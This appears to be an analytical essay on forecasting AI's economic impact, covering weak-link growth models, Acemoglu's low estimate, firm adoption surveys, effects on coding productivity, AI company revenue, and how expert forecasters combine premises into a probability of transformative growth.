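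The argument for explosive growth depends on AI replacing people in nearly all essential work. In Jones and Tonetti's model too, growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many growth models predict growth of 20 percent a year or more when machines can do every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is about how soon AI can do the last tasks.

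In July 2026, the blog Bayesian Investor predicted that general-purpose robots would match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and that growth would reach at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, the value of σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. The post also fairly criticizes the data for ending between 2017 and 2023, and so hardly covering the period in which AI became general-purpose.

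The prediction about robots is much less secure. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to physical work, although Thomas Kwa of METR put one recent system's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Jones mentions self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than 20 years since they completed a US military desert race in 2005. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software now learns well enough for ordinary engineering to solve the remaining problems. If so, we should see evidence by about 2030, long before we can settle the question from growth figures.

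AI might also create new weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last one will be checking AI's work. Even if AI carries out 99 percent of tasks, people's oversight of the remaining 1 percent limits growth. But output can still grow a lot before reaching that limit. If the tasks that make up 99 percent of the economy's costs could be done in unlimited amounts, the formula gives a sevenfold rise in output at σ = 0.3 and a hundredfold rise at σ = 0.5. Either would be transformative by most definitions if it happened within a few decades.

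AI research has weak links too. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), productivity rises sharply on the research tasks that AI can do, but the share of tasks that needs people shrinks too slowly and eventually limits overall progress. This matters for the objection about recursive self-improvement, because AI slowed by bottlenecks in its own research may not improve fast enough to remove bottlenecks elsewhere. People are the only weak links in Jones and Tonetti's current model, but in the podcast McDowell wrote up, Jones said that land and natural resources could be weak links too.

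### Acemoglu's estimate and the reply

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a low estimate without simulating the distant future. For modest cost savings, σ hardly matters, and the gain in productivity is roughly

share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and would save about 14 percent of costs on each. Multiplying the two gives 0.66 percent more TFP over the whole decade. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports that he lowers this to less than 0.53 percent, because AI will struggle with tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

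Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's method but questioned his inputs. Their estimate, according to Jones and Tonetti, is 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7 percent over ten years, which is more than ten times Acemoglu's. That would be a large gain for an economy that grows at about 2 percent, but it is far from explosive growth.

The share of tasks affected matters most here. Even if AI did unlimited amounts of Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks for free, output would rise by only about 5 percent at σ = 0.5, as long as nobody changed jobs. For a much larger gain, firms would have to use AI for many more tasks. Acemoglu published his figures in 2024, so he had no data on the systems of 2026. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* explains, his estimates of cost savings came mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, so they might be too high for harder work. But AI systems can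 now do much longer tasks, so his share of affected tasks looks too low, and underestimating that share can easily outweigh somewhat overestimating the savings.

His method also leaves out any speed-up in the discovery of new ideas. That is reasonable for a ten-year estimate if weak links in research slow discovery, as they did in drug development, but it is less reasonable over 30 years. Jones expects a slow start but still thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

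### One broken link

A capability can be important without adding much to GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that better health might be worth more to people than AI's effect on growth. The history of DNA sequencing is a reason to be cautious about when those health gains will arrive, since new drugs still have to go through trials.

Jones argues that the same weak links that slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can be enough to bring down the whole chain. For example, a criminal could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the Stanford podcast, he added the electric grid and said that AI able to match the best software engineers was either here already or would arrive within five years.

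In the formula, a low σ limits how much output rises when a service expands and increases how much it falls when the service is cut. If a service accounts for 2 percent of costs and σ = 0.5, making it unlimited raises total output by 2 percent. Losing half of it lowers output by 2 percent, losing 90 percent lowers output by 15 percent, and losing 99 percent lowers output by two-thirds. These figures are illustrations, since real systems have backups and an outage may last only days.

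Weak links also limit attacks. Someone who wants to spread a dangerous virus has to obtain materials, grow the virus and release it, and AI can't do that physical work, however good it is at biology on a screen. A cyberattack takes place almost entirely in software, where AI is already strongest, so less holds it back. Defenders also have AI, but they have to protect every important link, because an attacker needs to find only one they missed. An economist can therefore expect, without contradiction, that growth will stay near 2 percent for decades and that serious AI-assisted cyberattacks will come within a few years. Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of one percent of American GDP.

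## How fast organisations adopt AI, and what adoption has produced

The adoption premise is that people and organisations will put AI to use within the forecast period. A firm can have access to an AI system for years without using it, and even weekly use by staff may not change how the firm works. Deep use, in which a firm reorganises its main work around AI, is rarer, and a measurable gain in output or profit may come even later. Access, use, deep use and results grow at different rates, so a forecaster who cites only the fastest will expect the effects too soon.

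### Many users, few measured results

Access spread almost at once, because anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Use has also grown quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. The first three doublings took less than eight months each on average. Over the past year the number of users grew 50 percent, a doubling time of about 20 months, although the last 200 million joined in about two months. The number of users cannot exceed the world's population of 8.3 billion, so it can double fewer than three more times.

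Someone who asks ChatGPT one question about a recipe in a week counts as a weekly user. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports more than 100 million paying users, about 8 percent of the weekly total. That is up from roughly 59 million in February, so paid use is growing faster than use as a whole.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the wording of the survey question. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the answers in late 2025 that firms using AI employed 11 percent of American workers, a percentage point less than before. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. On the new question, the share of firms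 using AI was 18 percent, rising to 22 percent eight months later, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Joining the old series to the new one produces a jump that comes largely from the change in wording.

The table also uses McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, and a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most.

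| What is counted | Earlier | Latest | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 800 million | 1.2 billion | 1.5× |
| US firms using AI (new Census question) | 18% | 22% | 1.35× |
| Goldman Sachs' small businesses using AI | 77% | 86% | 1.1× |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up AI agents | 27% | 40% | 1.5× |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | about 37% | 37% | 1.0× |

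METR's time horizons have recently grown about eightfold a year, far faster than anything in the table. Of the small businesses, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (@IT, 2026) reports that 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 percent said it had made no difference to their productivity over the previous three years. The average productivity gain was 0.29 percent. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28 percent never used it. They expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, though 60 percent expected none. *High hopes* (klementoninvesting, 2026) notes that the gain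 so far is close to Daron Acemoglu's low forecast. However, the interviews ended in January 2026, before most of the year in which large firms began to scale up AI agents.

### Forty years from the power station to the electric factory

Electric motors also spread for decades before they raised productivity much. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used their history to explain why computers had so far added so little to economic growth. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until around 1920.

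In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners had to place the machines near the shafts, often on several floors, and run the whole system even when they needed only one machine. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but they gained more when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest.

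Owners waited because their old buildings still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and few engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory. In the 1920s, productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in a similar position to a factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Its small gains so far are weak evidence of how much it could gain by reorganising. But the forty-year delay before electrification raised factory productivity is a poor estimate of the delay for AI, because much of that delay came from the long life of factory buildings, and an accounting department can reorganise without replacing its building.

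### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can even make productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 employees off their usual work to redesign its procedures. Its measured output falls by about 5 percent, because statisticians generally don't count a better procedure as investment, as they would a new machine. A few years later, the new procedures raise output without any recorded increase in inputs, so productivity looks better than it is. The three economists estimated that counting this hidden investment related to computers and software would have put American total factor productivity in 2017 about 16 percent above its official level.

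To see how much growth this could hide today, let h be the share of true output that goes into uncounted investment. Then, approximately,

measured growth = true growth − yearly rise in h

If uncounted spending on reorganisation, h, rises from 1 to 2 percent of output within a year, measured growth for that year is one percentage point too low. If h then stays at 2 percent, it no longer affects measured growth. Hiding ten points of growth in a single year would require American firms to move an extra 10 percent of GDP, or about $3.3 trillion, into uncounted reorganisation. Executives use AI for only an hour and a half a week, so their firms are probably not reorganising on that scale. The J-curve could easily hide a modest effect of AI on growth, but it can't hide explosive growth.

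American labour productivity (output per hour worked outside farming) was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 percent in the title is the change over that single quarter, converted to a yearly rate. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, but this faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth of 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, so productivity growth has slowed while the use of AI has spread.

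We can't conclude much from that slowdown either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.4 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026), then raised the estimate to 2.1 percent three months later. An AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point would be smaller than that revision.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is the work that AI has changed most, so the results of deep use should appear there first. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues follow one company before and after it told its developers to double their output with AI. They measure output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally checks before they go in. AI came to write about 90 percent of these. The researchers estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer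 submitted about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, close to the target.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while an AI system reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

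Reversals per developer at the company rose 1.4-fold, less than pull requests did, so developers did not undo a larger share of their changes. This is mildly reassuring, but developers only reverse the mistakes they notice, and with less human review they may notice fewer. AI-written changes took 22 percent longer to complete than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. A pull request is also only a step towards a product, so even a true doubling of pull requests would not show how much the company's customers gained.

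*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares changes in developers' work after they started using an AI tool with changes in similar developers' work over the same period. Autocomplete raised commits (saved changes to code) by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases.

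Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. One reason may be that people have limited time for apps. Marketplace figures also leave out software that firms write for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

They use weak links to explain why releases rose less than code did, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. If the standard weak-link formula holds with this elasticity, and a 2.8-fold rise in coding led to 1.3 times as many releases, unlimited coding would lead to only 1.33 times as many. Developers would already have most of the gain they can get from faster coding alone. Any large further gain would require speeding up or removing the human steps, as the company in the other study did when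 it let AI review most of its code.

### What customers pay

AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that adoption is deeper than the surveys suggest. Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026), its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, so these figures are more reliable than the "run rates" that companies leak to the press. Sacra, a research firm, lists quarterly revenue for 2026 of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion, but figures for part of a year normally don't need an audit.

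Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. At the slower rate, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Use therefore grew somewhat faster than revenue. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter level, a commitment that makes sense only if the company expects much more growth.

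OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The company's reported run rates are less reliable. OpenAI told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion a year at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, but another report put it at $70 billion. By its own adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, so some customers might buy less if they had to pay the full cost. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of 3 percent of revenue.

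Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the quarter, between five and six times as much as a year earlier, though the sum is approximate because they count revenue differently. That is a yearly rate of $108 billion, or about a third of one percent of US GDP, and part of it comes from customers abroad. If customers gain three times what they pay, the benefit is about 1 percent of GDP. Revenue can therefore grow fivefold in a year without a visible effect on national productivity.

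Suppose this combined revenue R grows by a constant factor each year while GDP, starting at $33 trillion, grows by 5 percent including inflation. The number of years until revenue equals 10 percent of GDP is

ln(0.1 · GDP / R) / ln(growth factor / 1.05)

| Revenue each year | Reaches 10% of US GDP |
|---|---|
| 4.7× (Anthropic's pace in the third quarter) | late 2028 |
| 3× | late 2029 |
| 2× | late 2031 |
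| 1.5× | early 2036 |

If the two companies' revenue kept tripling at the same rate, it would exceed the whole of US GDP by early 2032, so the tripling has to stop, but the formula can't be used to predict when. By late 2029, when revenue would reach 10 percent of GDP, either the trend must have broken or AI must have become a very large part of the economy. American workers receive 53 percent of output in the business sector outside farming. If the same share applied to the whole economy, 10 percent of GDP would equal nearly a fifth of all workers' pay. Customers would spend that much only if AI replaced a lot of labour or let them produce much more, and the tripling doesn't establish that it will do either.

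The trend could break much earlier. To stay on the tripling path, the two companies need combined revenue of about $81 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and $243 billion in the third quarter of 2028. Revenue of $50 billion in the 2027 quarter would still be very fast growth, but if that slower pace continued, the 10 percent date would come nearly three years later.

### Decades of diffusion, or AI that does the installing

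In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Better methods can arrive every few months, but organisations have to retrain staff, change procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Where errors can kill, as in medicine, users and regulators also want evidence that takes years to collect.

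Narayanan and Kapoor distrust headline counts of users because they don't show how often people use AI, and the table of adoption figures has the same limitation. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but they used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI can spread much faster than earlier technologies, partly because it can do the integration work itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent could read a firm's manuals, write the software that connects old systems and learn the procedures much as a new employee would. In the group's scenario, the most important early adopters are the AI companies, which use their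 systems for research and don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt them. METR's findings at Anthropic support this point about early adopters.

Some products now work roughly as the AI Futures Project expected. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, connect to a customer's existing email and calendar. According to Mediasat, each has its own remote computer for browsing websites and can sign in to accounts with the user's permission. Nobody has to rebuild a website for them, but the user still confirms every payment because somebody has to be responsible for the money.

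The factory owners David describes were slow to electrify partly because their buildings lasted a long time and partly because few people knew how to design new ones. Long-lived buildings are much less of an obstacle in office work, and AI may well ease the shortage of expertise. But firms must still decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The software company that stopped having people review a third of its code made that decision within about a year, under pressure from its own managers. A hospital that wanted to do the same with prescriptions would have to satisfy its regulator, its insurer and its doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that adoption will take decades is therefore more plausible for medicine than for software, and an average for the whole economy hides this difference.

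Early use of AI has spread faster than early use of electric motors. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power about 17 years after the first power stations, while AI assisted with up to 3.5 percent of working hours less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The comparison slightly overstates AI's lead, because a motor did the whole job of supplying power, whereas a chatbot may only have helped with an email.

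If the share of American firms using AI follows a logistic curve through the Census figures of 18 and 22 percent, it will reach half around 2030 and 80 percent around 2033, about a decade after ChatGPT appeared. This rough projection includes firms that use AI only slightly, and because both Census figures are rounded, the first date could easily be off by a year. On a logistic curve, the odds that a firm uses AI grow by a constant percentage, here about 45 percent a year. If AI agents are taking over integration work, that percentage should start to rise, and so should the share of firms with AI in their core operations.

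## Putting the trend and its constraints into one forecast

Suppose someone claims that "task horizons double every four months, so AI will transform the US economy within three years". To estimate the probability of this, a forecaster has to combine all four premises. The probabilities in this example are illustrative guesses, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

### Fixing the outcome and extending the line

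"Transform" needs a threshold that people can check later. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects growth scenarios ranging from 0.12 percentage points a year above the historical trend, based on Daron Acemoglu's work, to 30 percent a year, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought possible by the end of the decade. One threshold between these extremes is for inflation-adjusted US GDP to rise at least 10 percent above its previous peak within four quarters, by the end of 2029. An economy growing 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years, and the US economy has not grown that fast in any calendar year since the Second World War.

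The same paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. By this threshold, AI would not have transformed the economy.

A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles nine times in three years, which multiplies it by 512. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach about 8,200 hours, or some four working years. The result is sensitive to the doubling time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses estimates of 4 and 4.5 months. At 4.5 months, the horizon would double only eight times and reach about two working years.

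The starting point is even less certain. METR's 16 hours is a minimum for a system it tested in the spring of 2026, at 50 percent success on tasks that a program can score. Ramez Naam estimated 16 minutes for real research tasks inside OpenAI, at 80 percent success. Nine doublings of 16 minutes give 137 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. Both forecasts assume the same growth rate over the same three years, but a system that can manage four-year projects would affect the economy very differently from one that can manage three-week projects.

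### Three paths for the trend

Under the x/(T + x) rule, a trend that began in the spring of 2024 has about a 55 percent chance of changing within three years, but the rule doesn't predict the direction of the change. A slowdown is plausible because memory chips are scarce and finance is tighter, and METR's findings at Anthropic make further acceleration plausible too. So the forecaster might split the 55 percent between the two and leave 45 percent for the current pace continuing.

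| Path | Time per doubling | Horizon after three years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 8 months | 360 hours (nine weeks) | 30% |
| Continued | 4 months | 8,200 hours (four years) | 45% |
| Accelerating | 4 months at first, then 5% less each time | 52,000 hours (26 years) | 25% |

The last horizon depends heavily on how much less time each doubling takes than the one before, and that number is invented. If it were 10 percent, the horizon would be about 30,000 working years after three years, and the formula would reach infinity four months later. Neither figure means much as the length of a task, so for this path the forecaster should instead imagine AI doing most of the research done on computers.

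Averaging the three horizons would also mislead. The weighted average is about 17,000 hours, twice the horizon on the continued path, because most of it comes from the accelerating path. Keeping the paths separate and considering how each would affect the economy is safer.

### From capability to growth

For each path, the forecaster needs three more probabilities: that performance on real work keeps up with test results, that AI at this level could raise output enough if firms used it widely, and that firms do use it widely by 2029. Each probability in the table is conditional on the outcomes to its left.

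| Path | Weight | Real work keeps up | Output can rise enough | Adoption in time | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Continued | 45% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Accelerating | 25% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 6.0% |

The total is about 9 percent. A boom with another cause would also meet the threshold, but it is hard to think of a cause that could produce a large enough boom within three years.

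AI's performance on real work is most likely to keep up with the trend on the accelerating path, because AI can hardly speed up its own development without being good at real research.

The weak-link formula helps estimate how much work AI would have to take over to raise output growth. If the economy would otherwise grow 2 percent, AI has to add about 8 percent in a single year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would have to take over tasks that account for 7 percent of the economy's costs within that year, and do unlimited amounts of them. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would have to take over 16 percent. If everyone it displaced immediately found equally useful work, 4 to 5 percent would be enough. Software is only about 2 percent of GDP, so even unlimited programming would not add 8 percent by itself. AI would also have to take over a good deal of other office work within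 the year.

The adoption estimates are low because executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for about an hour and a half a week. The estimates are higher on the accelerating path because very capable agents could do much of the integration work themselves.

About 70 percent of the total comes from the accelerating path, although its weight is only 25 percent. If the forecaster became certain that horizons would keep doubling every four months, the forecast would fall from 9 to about 5 percent. In this example, most of the probability of transformation comes from the chance that AI improves faster than the trend, rather than from the steady trend on which the claim is based.

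### Which input matters most

The next table changes one column at a time. Each set of values lists the slowing, continued and accelerating paths in that order.

| Input changed | Cautious values | Forecast | Bold values | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the paths | 45, 45, 10% | 5% | 15, 35, 50% | 14% |
| Real work keeps up | 20, 30, 50% | 5% | 80, 90, 95% | 11% |
| Output can rise enough | 0, 2, 5% | 0.7% | 20, 60, 95% | 15% |
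| Adoption in time | 5, 10, 20% | 3% | 40, 60, 80% | 15% |

The output premise changes the forecast most, by a factor of more than 20. This is partly because the table gives it a very wide range, but people who have studied the question do disagree that much. An economist who accepts every other number but thinks weak links will hold growth down gets less than 1 percent, while someone who expects AI to remove the weak links gets 15 percent.

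The choice of threshold matters about as much. If the threshold were 5 percent growth instead of 10, the forecaster might raise the output column to 25, 60 and 85 percent and the adoption column to 30, 50 and 70 percent, which gives a total of 21 percent. With a threshold of 30 percent growth, the total would be around 1 percent.

### Premises that rise and fall together

A common shortcut is to estimate the probability of each premise separately and multiply them. In the example, the chance that horizons grow at least as fast as now is 70 percent, and the other three chances, averaged over the three paths, are 62 percent that real work keeps up, 32 percent for output and 32 percent for adoption. Multiplying the four gives 4.4 percent, half the correct total.

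The product is too low because the premises tend to hold in the same circumstances. If AI accelerates, it is also more likely to be useful at work, take over many kinds of task and spread quickly. Multiplying the average probabilities treats these outcomes as independent. Estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, as in the path table, corrects this.

One premise coming true could also make another less likely. The blogger thezvi points out that AI companies or governments may deliberately limit the pace of progress. If they responded to a rapid acceleration by restricting the newest systems, adoption would be less likely than if the current trend continued, and multiplying the averages could give too high a figure.

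The reverse mistake is to raise the probability of every premise because of one favourable trend. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four premises a 50 percent probability, which makes the probability of all four 6 percent. METR then announces a new record time horizon, and the forecaster raises each premise to 70 percent, bringing the total to 24 percent. If the record supported only the persistence premise, the total should have risen to about 9 percent.

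Evidence supports a premise if it would be less likely were the premise false. A record time horizon would be much less likely if progress had stalled, so it supports the persistence premise. It would be about equally likely whether the economy's elasticity of substitution were 0.3 or 0.9, so it neither supports nor undermines the output premise. High spending on data centres is harder to classify because investors may be responding to METR's chart, in which case counting the spending as evidence would partly count the chart twice.

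### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how people combine these steps. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

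Each respondent divided 100 percent among three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

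Economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent on average, the moderate one 47 and the rapid one 14. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18. The respondents then forecast GDP growth both overall and for each scenario. These are the median forecasts of average yearly growth:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
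|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even when forecasters assume that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the median forecast in each of the four groups is for economic growth well below 10 percent. Overall growth forecasts were only slightly higher among economists who thought rapid progress more likely than their colleagues did.

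The economists' answers are fairly consistent with one another. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the three scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5 percent, which matches their overall forecast. By the same calculation, news about AI capabilities should have little effect on that forecast, since doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28 percent, at the expense of the slow scenario, would raise expected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points.

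Karger and colleagues also split the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into its sources. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16 percent of the variance, while disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters disagree mostly about AI progress and much less about its economic effects. The breadth of the scenarios may explain part of the conflict, since two economists could both consider "rapid" progress but imagine quite different AI systems.

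The economists mostly attributed their moderate forecasts to slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with about 24 percent of working hours in 2030, up from roughly 3 percent in 2024. Others mentioned the years needed to build power plants and data centres, an ageing population and political instability. Karger and colleagues report that the survey respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such problems.

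The forecasts for 2025–29 are weaker evidence about the claim than they seem, because they are five-year averages. If the economy grew 2.5 percent in each of the first four years and 10 percent in the fifth, the average would be only 4 percent. The forecasts for 2045–49 don't have this problem, because by then firms would have had about 15 years to use AI that surpassed people at most tasks. Even so, the median economist expected only one percentage point of extra growth and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent.

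One extra point is close to what the weak-link formula gives under pessimistic assumptions. If AI could do half of all paid labour in unlimited amounts, with an elasticity of 0.3 and nobody changing jobs, the gain would be 19 percent, or 0.9 points a year over 20 years. The rapid scenario goes further because it includes robots and most cognitive work, and 20 years is long enough for many people to change jobs. The economists' median therefore looks low unless adoption takes several decades. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth because the survey displayed it prominently.

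### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Expert panels have badly underestimated AI on some tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the survey of economists, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

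The institute now runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's February 2026 blog post gave a very different account of one set of results than the full report did, so the full reports of such surveys are worth checking. Karger and colleagues compare the results of their economic survey with those of a panel survey run in February 2026. The panel survey's respondents thought rapid AI progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

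Forecasters have also expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a group that overestimated progress on 2025 benchmarks, although its author doesn't think the group as a whole should change its views much. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several bolder claims, and rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did.

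*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contained enough numerical predictions for the project to grade it later. It predicted that agents would score 85 percent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), the best systems had reached 80 percent in August and 82 percent by the end of September. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, overall, the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that continued, an event the scenario placed in October 2027 would happen around February 2029. But one of the graders said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario.

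The group's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) made the group's dates only slightly earlier.

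The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. With such an AI, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's findings. Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

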